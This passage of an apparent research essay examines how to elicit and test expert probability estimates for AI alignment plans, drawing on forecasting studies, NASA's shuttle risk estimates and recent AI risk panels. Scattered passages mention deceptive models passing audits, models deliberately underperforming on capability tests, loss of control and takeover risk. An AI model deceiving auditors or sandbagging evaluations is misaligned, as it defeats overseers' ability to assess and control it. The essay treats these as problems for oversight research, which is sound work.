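An analyst can instead look for near-term events that should change the final estimate. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially.

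The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight skilled forecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how high they would put the extinction risk if it happened and if it didn't. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how much a forecaster should expect the answer to each question to change their estimate of the risk. A question about an event that would change the estimate a lot but almost certainly won't happen therefore gets a low value.

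They compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). But even the new questions were not very informative. One of the best, on whether AI systems would do something like freeze many people's assets or stop them from voting by 2030, had 3.6% of the maximum possible value. The best question from the websites, about success in aligning superintelligence, had 0.28%.

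Eight people is a small sample, and these forecasters were relatively sceptical about AI risk. The experts tended to find questions about alignment more informative than the forecasters did, so an analyst's choice of panel affects which questions look important. The values also depend on people's predictions of how they will change their minds. Nobody has yet tested those predictions, and people who forecast events well may not be good at forecasting their own changes of mind. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

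Early events may also resolve very little of the disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for questions that divided them and would be settled by 2030. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap.

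This is partly because the groups agreed about much of what would happen first. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed more about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. If two experts give the same answer to a seed question, its result can't show which of them is right about the target.

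### Milestones with deadlines

An alignment plan with deadlines can provide its own early events. Christiano, for instance, thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. An analyst could ask ARC to name a result it should have by then, and ask experts how reaching or missing it would change their estimates.

Suppose an expert gives a plan a 10% chance of success. She thinks the team would reach a certain milestone on time in 80% of the worlds where the plan eventually succeeds and in 30% of those where it fails. Out of 100 possible worlds, the plan succeeds in 10, and the team reaches the milestone in 8 of these. The plan fails in the other 90, and the team reaches the milestone in 27 of those. Her estimate should therefore become

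P(success given reached) = 8 / (8 + 27) ≈ 23%

P(success given missed) = 2 / (2 + 63) ≈ 3%.

The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the 35% chance of reaching the milestone and the 65% chance of missing it, is still 10%. The interviewer can use this to check her answers. If she had said that reaching the milestone would raise her estimate to 40% and missing it would leave it at 10%, she would have contradicted herself. She should also expect to remain quite uncertain after learning whether the milestone was reached, since that reduces her expected squared penalty by only about 10%, from 0.090 to 0.081.

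The size of the update depends on how often failing plans reach the milestone. If they did so 60% of the time instead of 30%, reaching it would raise her estimate only to 13%. Failing alignment plans could easily reach a milestone that often, because a deceptive model might pass the same audits as a safe one. A better milestone would be one that is hard to reach unless the plan's central idea works, such as finding most of the deceptive behaviours that an independent team had planted in a new model.

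Each further milestone needs new probabilities. If a second milestone also had probabilities of 80% and 30%, whether or not the team had reached the first, reaching both would raise the estimate to 44%. But a team that reached the first might be likely to reach the second even if the plan was going to fail. If the probabilities for the second milestone were 95% and 80% once the team had reached the first, reaching both would raise the estimate to only 26%.

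Before the deadline, the analyst should collect these probabilities, define the milestone precisely, and set a rule for late results. Otherwise, someone who wants to keep their old estimate can decide afterwards that the milestone was too easy or didn't matter.

Milestones can also test experts' views of the plan itself. Suppose an optimist gives the plan a 60% chance of success and a pessimist gives it 1%, but both accept the original estimates of an 80% chance of reaching the milestone if the plan will succeed and 30% if it will fail. The optimist should then forecast a 60% chance that the team reaches the milestone and the pessimist about 31%, so reaching it would favour the optimist by about two to one. But if the pessimist thinks failing plans reach the milestone 60% of the time, both experts will forecast about 60%, and the result won't help show who is right. The analyst would have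 to find out why the pessimist expects this, then look for a milestone that both agree a failing plan would rarely reach.

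## How far should people with a stake in the plan be trusted to estimate it?

People who expect an alignment plan to work often helped write it or work for the company that did. NASA relied on people in a similar position to judge the safety of the space shuttle. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote an appendix to the official accident report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986). He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

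The shuttle flew 135 times and lost its crew twice, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

The engineers were also too optimistic about the early flights. In 2011 NASA reassessed the risk of those flights using what it had learned in 30 years. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives NASA's new estimate of the risk of loss as 1 in 12 for the first flight. collectSPACE gives 1 in 10 for each of the 16 flights up to and including Challenger's last. The second estimate may be a little high, since at 1 in 10 NASA would have had only an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last without a loss.

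Benjamin and colleagues also worked out the risk a careful analyst could have estimated at the time, without what the two accidents later revealed. Just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times that estimate. If the real risk was 1 in 10, the analyst would have said about 1 in 50. The engineers' estimate was half the analyst's, while the managers' was too low by a factor of 2,000, even given only what NASA already knew.

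### How the managers got their number

Feynman thought the managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or might have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

There is some evidence for the first. Harry Jones (2021), in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, writes that the shuttle was unpopular and NASA had to inflate its promises to win support. A leaking seal in a solid-fuel booster destroyed Challenger. Before that, when NASA planned to launch a spacecraft carrying plutonium, analysts had found that solid-fuel boosters failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers put the rate at around 1 in 100 and complained that the analysts had assigned risk levels arbitrarily, "apparently per sponsor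 direction".

But bad news also failed to reach senior managers. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History* describes how NASA rejected its engineers' judgment that the design of the booster joint was unacceptable, then minimised the problem in management briefings. Congress's auditor, GAO, adds that the commission criticised some managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of telling their superiors. A senior manager could therefore have given, in good faith, a risk estimate that was far too low.

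The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose research Jones summarises, concluded that the managers made a mistake within the rules and did not commit misconduct. They had seen damaged seals so often that the damage seemed normal. Feynman describes an earlier flight on which hot gas eroded a seal by a third of its radius. Officials called this "a safety factor of three", although the designers had never meant the seals to erode. Meanwhile, Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. An AI company could make the same mistake if its audits kept finding unexpected kinds of deception and it took each release without a disaster as evidence that the audits were good enough.

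The most pessimistic insider can also be wrong. According to Jones, a NASA analysis gave the Apollo programme less than a 5% chance of success. The agency's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the analyses. Apollo landed six crews on the Moon and lost nobody in space. Jones thinks awareness of the danger made the engineers unusually careful. If so, the estimate could have been reasonable when the analysts made it and still have been a poor forecast.

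### Money, loyalty, selection and social pressure

An employee who owns shares in an AI company has an obvious reason to state a low risk. But financial and career interests can also raise an estimate, because a safety organisation finds it easier to raise funds if the danger is large and its own work would reduce it. Hubinger's warning about extinction was awkward for his employer, which is evidence that he meant it, but not that he was right. Chivers reports that Christiano warned "Most people could die" while announcing a new safety role at OpenAI. He may have wanted to make the role look important, or he may have taken it because of the danger, and we can't tell which from the warning.

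Researchers may also be loyal to a method they have spent years developing, even if they have no money at stake. Feynman collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance per mission |
|---|---|
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
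| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers were far more confident in their engines than Marshall's were, perhaps out of pride, commercial interest or better knowledge. The independent engineer had the least at stake, but his estimate of 1 to 2 in 100 fits the later record worst. The main engines caused neither of the two shuttle losses. If the risk per flight had been 2 in 100, the chance of 135 flights without an engine-caused loss would have been under 7%. That chance would have been 26% at 1 in 100 and 64% at Marshall's 1 in 300. This isn't a clean test, because engineers kept improving the engines, but it gives no reason to think that the person with the smallest stake was the most accurate.

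An analyst can test whether loyalty biases researchers' estimates by asking them about one another's methods as well as their own. Suppose researchers on average give their own methods a 60% chance of passing an independent test, and their colleagues give the same methods 40%. If about 60% pass, the developers knew something their colleagues didn't, but if about 40% pass, they overrated their own work. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of one explanation would take about 37 independent results on average, so an analyst would have to pool results from many researchers rather than judge one person.

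Selection can bias a laboratory's estimate even if every employee is honest and has no favourite method. Suppose the right probability that a plan fails is 20%, and that half of all alignment researchers think it is 10% while the other half think it is 30%. If 80% of the optimists but only 20% of the pessimists would work for the laboratory behind the plan, its researchers' average estimate will be 14%. The average will be 26% at an organisation that attracts the opposite mix, and asking more people at either place won't correct the error.

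Estimates of AI risk can differ widely between organisations. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed 44 people who worked on long-term AI safety. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The average answer was 80% among respondents at MIRI and about 21% among those at OpenAI. Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, and the survey can't show whether people chose an employer who shared their views or picked up those views there.

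Colleagues can also affect whether a probability seems high or low. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave a talk in 2023 on how a company might align very powerful AI if it had to do so soon. He later wrote that if companies followed such a plan and deployed the AI within ten years, the chance of AI takeover would be something like 10% to 20%, and that he regretted having sounded so relaxed about it. That range had come to feel "pretty chill and low" because his own estimate had once been much higher and he spent a lot of time arguing with people whose estimates were higher than his. In those arguments he ended up defending the plan. He realised his error mostly by talking to Greenblatt and to Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards for AI companies.

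Shlegeris says that the arguments changed his attitude to his estimate, but he doesn't say that they changed the estimate itself. An analyst who asked him whether the plan was "reasonably safe" might therefore have got a misleading answer, and might have avoided this by asking for a probability.

Social pressure can affect estimates too. One participant in a 2020 survey of AI safety researchers later described feeling uneasy about giving 65% to outcomes that they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. They had also noticed that they gave unusually low estimates when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting. Somebody who works among pessimists may feel the opposite pressure, because an estimate of 1% could make them look as if they didn't understand the problem. It isn't clear which pressure is stronger overall. If people were mostly afraid of sounding alarmist, anonymous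 surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements. Bensinger's anonymous survey did, but three others with similar questions produced notably lower estimates than his.

### Can colleagues say whom to trust?

If experts knew which of their colleagues had good judgment, an analyst could ask them and skip the seed questions. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested this at six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The participants rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions in their field. They then answered five to ten such questions privately, usually discussed them as a group, and answered them again in private.

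Participants' ratings of their own and each other's expertise had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any of the six workshops, before or after the discussion. People with more years of experience got higher ratings in all six, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84, but people with more publications got significantly higher ratings in only two. Participants' self-ratings closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, even in workshops where most had just met and had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person.

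Each workshop had at most 25 people, so Burgman and colleagues could easily have missed a modest correlation. Combining their six results for the final answers, with more weight for larger groups, gives a positive correlation of about 0.18 between experts' reputation and accuracy, just short of statistical significance. If the correlation is real, reputation explains about 3% of the variation in accuracy, which is far too little to decide whose estimate of an alignment plan to believe.

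Colson and Cooke report that Aspinall and Cooke's *Quantifying scientific uncertainty from expert judgement elicitation* (2013) also found a poor match between peer rankings and performance. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them can also produce a pooled estimate with very poor calibration.

In Burgman's workshops, the group's average answer after discussion was about as accurate as its best-regarded member's, or more so. This comparison somewhat favors the group, because it uses that member's answers from before the discussion, and discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop. Still, a sponsor would usually have gained nothing by hiring only the best-regarded member. Experts also resisted testing less than one might fear. Only one of 124 participants refused to let the researchers use their answers.

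### Would outsiders do better?

Outsiders estimated the failure rate of the shuttle's boosters far better than NASA's managers did, and they didn't need inside knowledge of NASA to do it. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

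An outsider assessing an alignment plan has no large set of similar plans to compare it with. Much of the evidence is in a company's unpublished results, including failed experiments, so someone who sees only the published papers will probably judge the plan too favourably. Outsiders also often know less about AI in general. Superforecasters and AI specialists both underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, but the superforecasters, who had less at stake in AI, underestimated it by more.

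Outsiders have reasons to be biased too. A rival company gains if the plan looks bad. An academic who has spent ten years calling AI takeover science fiction, or calling it inevitable, has a reputation to protect. People who agree to spend a week estimating the risk of takeover are also likely to have strong views about it already.

These are good arguments against leaving the estimates entirely to outsiders, but they don't justify leaving them to insiders. A company's staff and its critics are often biased in different directions, so a reader can learn more from both sets of estimates than from either alone. An analyst also shouldn't exclude everyone with a stake. That would have excluded the shuttle's engineers, whose careers depended on the programme but whose estimates were much better than their managers'.

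Insiders should be the main source on what a plan involves, what the company has tried and what went wrong. Their probabilities should be included in the estimate, but given no extra weight unless their accuracy on test questions justifies it.

### Remedies

A mixed panel does most to correct for selection. For a company's alignment plan, it could include the company's staff, former staff, researchers at other laboratories, and people who turned down a job there because they thought the work was too dangerous. The panel's expertise should vary too. The organisers of the elicitation on XMRV, a supposed human virus that turned out to be a laboratory contaminant, wanted leading researchers on that family of viruses. The group considered its estimates of how many people carried the virus "reasonable". A specialist in laboratory contamination might have been more useful than another virologist.

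The mix of company staff and outsiders on a panel also affects the pooled estimate. If staff on average put the risk of failure at 5% and outsiders put it at 30%, a panel of six staff and four outsiders averages 15%, while one of four staff and six outsiders averages 20%. No proportion is obviously correct, so the analyst should publish each group's average next to the pooled figure.

Another remedy is to have different people explain the plan and estimate its chances. SSHAC let the same earthquake scientist act as both proponent and evaluator, relying on people to switch roles. Shlegeris's experience suggests that switching is hard for someone used to defending a plan. NASA's software teams used a stricter arrangement, which Feynman thought was of the highest quality. After the developers checked their code, an independent group tested it for faults as a customer would. Everyone treated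 an error found at that stage as very serious, and only about six unexpected ones had occurred in the programme's history. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because the tests seemed unnecessary.

The developers of an alignment plan could present their evidence and answer questions, then leave before the panel gives its probabilities. A second team could argue that the plan will fail. The panel would lose some of the developers' judgment, which may be hard to put into words, but the analyst could recover part of it by asking the developers for their own probabilities and publishing them separately.

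Confidentiality helps with career worries and social pressure. The analyst can publish the names of the panel members and list each answer, with its reasons, under a code instead of a name. On a small panel, colleagues may still recognise an expert's reasoning, so each expert should be able to check the wording before publication. Confidentiality also makes the result harder for outsiders to trace, but an independent reviewer could hold the list that links names to codes and confirm that nobody had altered an answer. None of these measures addresses selection or an expert's sincere overconfidence in their own method.

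Experts should also disclose their employer, shares, funding and past public estimates, and whether the plan uses their own research. Readers can't tell from a list of interests how much to adjust an estimate, but the analyst can recalculate it without the experts who have a particular interest. Readers need to know if leaving out all the shareholders raises the estimated risk of failure from 12% to 30%, but there is little point in arguing about their shares if it only rises to 14%.

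Sponsors also have interests, which is another reason to decide in advance how to combine the experts' answers. Aspinall describes an elicitation for Kuwait's reparations claim after the 1991 Gulf War, in which six experts' best estimates of the number of deaths ranged from 13 to 2,874. Weighting the experts equally gave a pooled estimate of 82 deaths, while weighting them by performance gave 35. A claimant who could choose the method afterwards would have had a reason to prefer 82. The claim used 35, but the United Nations commission that judged it rejected the estimate as "not actual data".

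Access to unpublished results is the most useful remedy for outsiders' ignorance, and probably the hardest to get. A company could let panel members read its results under a confidentiality agreement, as some governments' AI institutes already do. But if the company chooses what they see, they may get the same filtered information as NASA's managers. The panel should be able to ask for every audit from a given period, including abandoned ones, and to question the people who ran them without their managers present. Reviewers who hope to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism, so the company should agree at the start how long access will last and give up the right to end it because of what the panel concludes.

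## What have AI risk assessors tried so far?

Since 2025, several groups have asked panels of experts to put probabilities on the dangers of AI. They have mostly used the Delphi method or a newer variant called IDEA, which are meant to improve judgments through feedback between experts. Seed questions are optional in both methods.

### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Experts read the same briefing, and each privately gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary that includes the reasons behind unusual answers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

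Anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous one, and lets the famous one back down without embarrassment. But the experts can't question each other directly, and some may move towards the group's average simply because it is the average.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the question, give a private estimate, and discuss their answers with each other. They then give a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, so the experts don't have to agree at the end. To reduce overconfidence, the full version asks each expert for four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest.

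### From a hacking test to a real attack

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried IDEA on a narrow question: if a cybercrime group has used a deceptive, targeted email to get into a large company's systems, how likely is it to succeed in creating and deploying malware there? Professional forecasters had earlier put the chance at 25% if the group had no help from AI.

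The panel looked at five hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve. Their estimates averaged 30% to 35% for the models of the time, and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

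These averages come from very few people. Nine experts attended the two-hour online workshop, in two groups. Two left halfway through, and Murray and colleagues excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. That left five people's answers on the harder tasks. On the fourth task, they answered as follows:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
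| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A thought a model this capable would give many criminals skills they lacked, while Group B thought isolated puzzles reveal little about the messy work of building real malware. An analyst who had run only one group could have reported 58% or 33%, and either figure would have looked like a consensus. With so few people, the wider gap could be due to chance, but it is another reason to run two separate panels.

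Discussion also seems to have corrected at least one mistake. On the easiest task, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30%.

The two groups had the same information about the AI model but disagreed about what a test result implies outside the test. Murray and colleagues conclude that more hacking puzzles would not help and recommend experiments that measure how much an AI model helps people carry out a realistic attack. A panel on an alignment plan would probably disagree similarly about what passing an audit implies about a model.

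### Estimating a year of damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a method for estimating the total harm from a type of attack. An analyst first estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage when an attack succeeds, assuming the attackers have no AI. A specialist reviews these figures. Experts then estimate how the figures would change if the attackers had AI models of increasing ability, again measured by benchmark tasks.

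Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, the three steps of an attack succeed with probabilities of 30%, 25% and 40%, and a successful attack costs $2 million. The expected damage is

100 × 10 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 × $2 million = $60 million a year.

If AI raises the middle probability from 25% to 35%, the damage rises to $84 million. If it also lets each group make 15 attempts instead of 10, the damage reaches $126 million. Someone who looked only at the malware step would miss that modest changes in several places can double the total.

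The experts give ranges, so a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. Each time, it picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and draws every value from that expert's ranges. Mixing values from different experts would hide the fact that an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others.

Building a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine such models, all of them about cyberattacks.

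Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers, a cybersecurity expert, by asking him to check 12 probabilities after secretly replacing three of them, and the reasons given for them, with false ones. He objected to all three. This shows that he was reading carefully, though he could still have shared the modellers' mistakes about the other nine. An analyst could easily do the same with the briefing for an alignment panel.

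Some of the method's predictions can be checked. One of the risk models predicts that once AI models master the BountyBench benchmark, certain criminal groups will carry out many more ransomware attacks in which they also steal data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. They also hope to register predictions before experiments on how much AI helps attackers. Those experiments would be a cleaner test, because AI models and criminals' habits are both changing quickly, which makes it hard to tell what caused a rise in attacks.

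Murray and colleagues also point out that every estimate based on the tests will be too low if testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities or the model deliberately does badly. They expect the probability of this to influence the result more than any other number in the calculation, even for cybercrime. Whether the tests understate a model's abilities is close to the main question in an assessment of whether developers can control a deceptive AI system.

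### Twenty-four risks and 272 experts

The largest of these panels covered many more dangers in much less detail. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, run from September to November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

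The experts did this for two futures. If organisations and governments took no further measures specific to AI, the average probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", it was above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. For AI misalignment, it was 9% with these efforts, 8 percentage points lower than without them.

This drop is a poor estimate of how much alignment work would help, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work and deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, so each expert may have imagined different ones. The probability of catastrophe fell by roughly half for misalignment, and by between 40% and 60% for weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and competition between developers. The similarity of these reductions across very different problems suggests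 that many experts were applying a general discount for effort. The 9% also includes outcomes less severe than takeover, such as an AI system doing $100 billion of damage before its developers shut it down.

It is also unclear how the 24 answers fit together. If each risk had a 5% chance and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 71%, even with the extra efforts. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated and that they did not ask for the overall probability. Asking would have helped check whether the answers were consistent. If the panel had answered 15%, its other answers would imply that whenever any catastrophe happened, at least eight of the 24 happened together on average. This is possible because one disaster could belong under several headings, but the experts would have had to explain it.

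Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they chose participants for their expertise in AI risk, not their forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They describe the averages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

### Replacing the panel with language models

Because human panels are slow and expensive, Lorenz and Fritz had language models play all the roles in a Delphi study. Five copies of a model served as panelists, each with a different professional background, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. The panelists gave estimates with reasons, another copy acted as facilitator and summarised them, and the panelists then revised their answers.

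Lorenz and Fritz checked the panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, provided the other agents' scores, and asked the panels to estimate the hidden one. Panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average across three benchmarks. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed which agents and benchmark the scores came from, the panels did far worse, so the panels had been using knowledge about the agents as well as patterns in the numbers.

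The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Depending on the benchmark, the ranges they considered plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is also the situation of anyone forecasting the behaviour of superintelligence.

The copies also varied less than one would expect from their job titles. In a study of ransomware, panelists with different backgrounds but the same underlying model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round, and by 0.5 points after reading the summary. Panelists with the same background but different underlying models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Five copies of one model are therefore more like one expert answering five times than a panel of five, and using several different models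 would help more than inventing more backgrounds.

Agreement with human experts is harder to interpret. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the Cybench pilot, GPT-5.1's answers were within 5 points of Group A's on average, but the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points. On ice sheets, the AI panels' median for 2050 under strong warming was about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm. Neither case yet has an outcome that shows whose estimates are better.

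Lorenz and Fritz could at least find out why some answers differed. In the ransomware study, the briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment among those victims is $550,000. The question asked about the average payment, but most of the AI panelists started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Reconvening a human panel would be harder. But an analyst who can rerun a panel for almost nothing might keep rewording the question until the answer looks right, so the analyst should publish every version.

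### How confident is a safety case?

Others have tried to attach a probability to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case usually ends in a flat statement such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable risk", with no estimate of how likely the statement is to be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to calculate that probability, using an argument that an AI model is not capable enough to add to the danger of cyberattacks.

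One analysis covered a small part of the argument with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in this part, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component. If the components are independent, the developer can multiply the seven confidences, and 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. The developer can also add the seven doubts of 0.7%, which total about 5%. This second method gives the lowest overall confidence consistent with the seven figures, however the components are related.

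The two methods' results differ more when the doubts are larger. With 90% confidence in each of the seven components, multiplying the probabilities gives 48% and adding the doubts gives 30%. If all seven doubts are about the same unknown fact, the right answer is 90%.

Even 95% confidence would be far too low where failure means catastrophe. By the second method, being 99.9% confident in the same seven components together would require a doubt of no more than about one in 7,000 about each. That would be hard to justify for some of the claims in the safety case. For example, the claim that the developer would take the system offline within a day of learning that it was no longer safe depends on whether executives would accept the consequences.

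For such claims, Barrett and colleagues also tried a Delphi panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. They tested it on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all settled after the model's training data ended, and found it better calibrated than the website's human forecasters. But the questions were general, so the test is little evidence of skill in judging safety claims. The weighting was also odd because it favored copies whose answers changed least between rounds. A copy that answered 50% every time would have had more influence than one that revised its answers in response to the others.

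Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence is hard to quantify, but that trying can improve a safety case by showing which doubts matter most. They recommend that developers bring in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in the argument.

### Who has been tested, and on what

In these studies, the language models faced more tests than the human experts did:

| Study | Test against known answers | Weights |
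|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, Cybench pilot | None described | Equal |
| Murray and colleagues, full method | Practice exercises for people; difficulty of hacking tasks for language models | Equal |
| Saeri and colleagues | None described | Equal |
| Lorenz and Fritz | Benchmark scores | Equal, or the median |
| Barrett and colleagues | 100 settled forecasting questions | By consistency between rounds |

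None of the five studies weighted its panelists by accuracy. Equal weights are reasonable when nobody has scored the experts, but the studies with human panelists could have scored theirs. The Cybench panel could have predicted which tasks the next AI model would solve. Saeri and colleagues had 272 panelists, close to the 320 in the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined. Asking the 272 ten seed questions would have shown how well specialists in AI risk judge their own uncertainty, which matters for every number in the study.

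### Practitioners' own doubts

Some of the people who built these methods are frank about their weaknesses. Murray and Papadatos co-wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts. They and their colleagues accept that nobody can show a risk model to be accurate without comparing it with outcomes, which the models are meant to prevent. They suggest testing parts of a model separately, for example by comparing one step with an experiment in which novices attempt a hacking task with AI's help.

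Participants also worried that detailed risk models could give a false sense of accuracy. A model with five quantities has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most current risk models treat all the quantities as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Risk models that cover only some possible scenarios will tend to underestimate total risk. That may be acceptable for deciding which defence to pay for first, since two models can give different damage estimates and still rank the defences in the same order. It is much less acceptable for deciding whether a system is safe enough to release, which is closer to the decision an alignment plan has to support.

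Few people understand both AI and the field in which it might do harm, so language models are an attractive substitute for human experts. But Jackson and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the models would be assessing systems of their own kind. More capable models might also recognise what an estimate is for and bias it. An analyst could reasonably use a language model to find gaps in an argument about alignment, where people can check each suggestion. But relying on a model for the probability that its successors will be safe would assume much of what the plan is supposed to establish.

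### The distance from an alignment plan

Most of this work is about people misusing AI to attack computers. Cybercrime is a sensible place to start because it has a history, known methods and measurable costs. Murray and colleagues believe their method would also work for loss of control, where AI systems escape human direction, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They note that loss of control has no baseline rate without AI to start from. Jackson and colleagues add that it has no agreed catalogue of steps like the one security analysts use for cyberattacks.

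Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, cover a wider range of dangers, including loss of control, but ask assessors for broad bands of likelihood instead of exact probabilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades how well existing experiments support the idea that AI systems have the properties needed to escape control. It finds the evidence weak, which it attributes to immature testing methods rather than low risk. Both papers deal with how AI could cause harm, but an alignment plan's success also depends on what its developers do about those dangers.

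Some forecasts come closer to assessing an alignment plan. McCaslin and colleagues examined a forecasting-website question about success in aligning superintelligence, and Greenblatt has given his own probabilities for several plans. Neither is a documented elicitation from tested experts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) proposes trying to quantify the probability of success for each of the most promising strategies for controlling AI. A panel could start from the methods above, particularly the pilot's separate groups and the planted errors, but it would also need seed questions about whether alignment techniques work.

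## Is a single probability the wrong thing to ask for?

Some critics doubt that any procedure could produce a number worth using. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a good forecasting record, and that forecasts of human extinction from AI have none of these.

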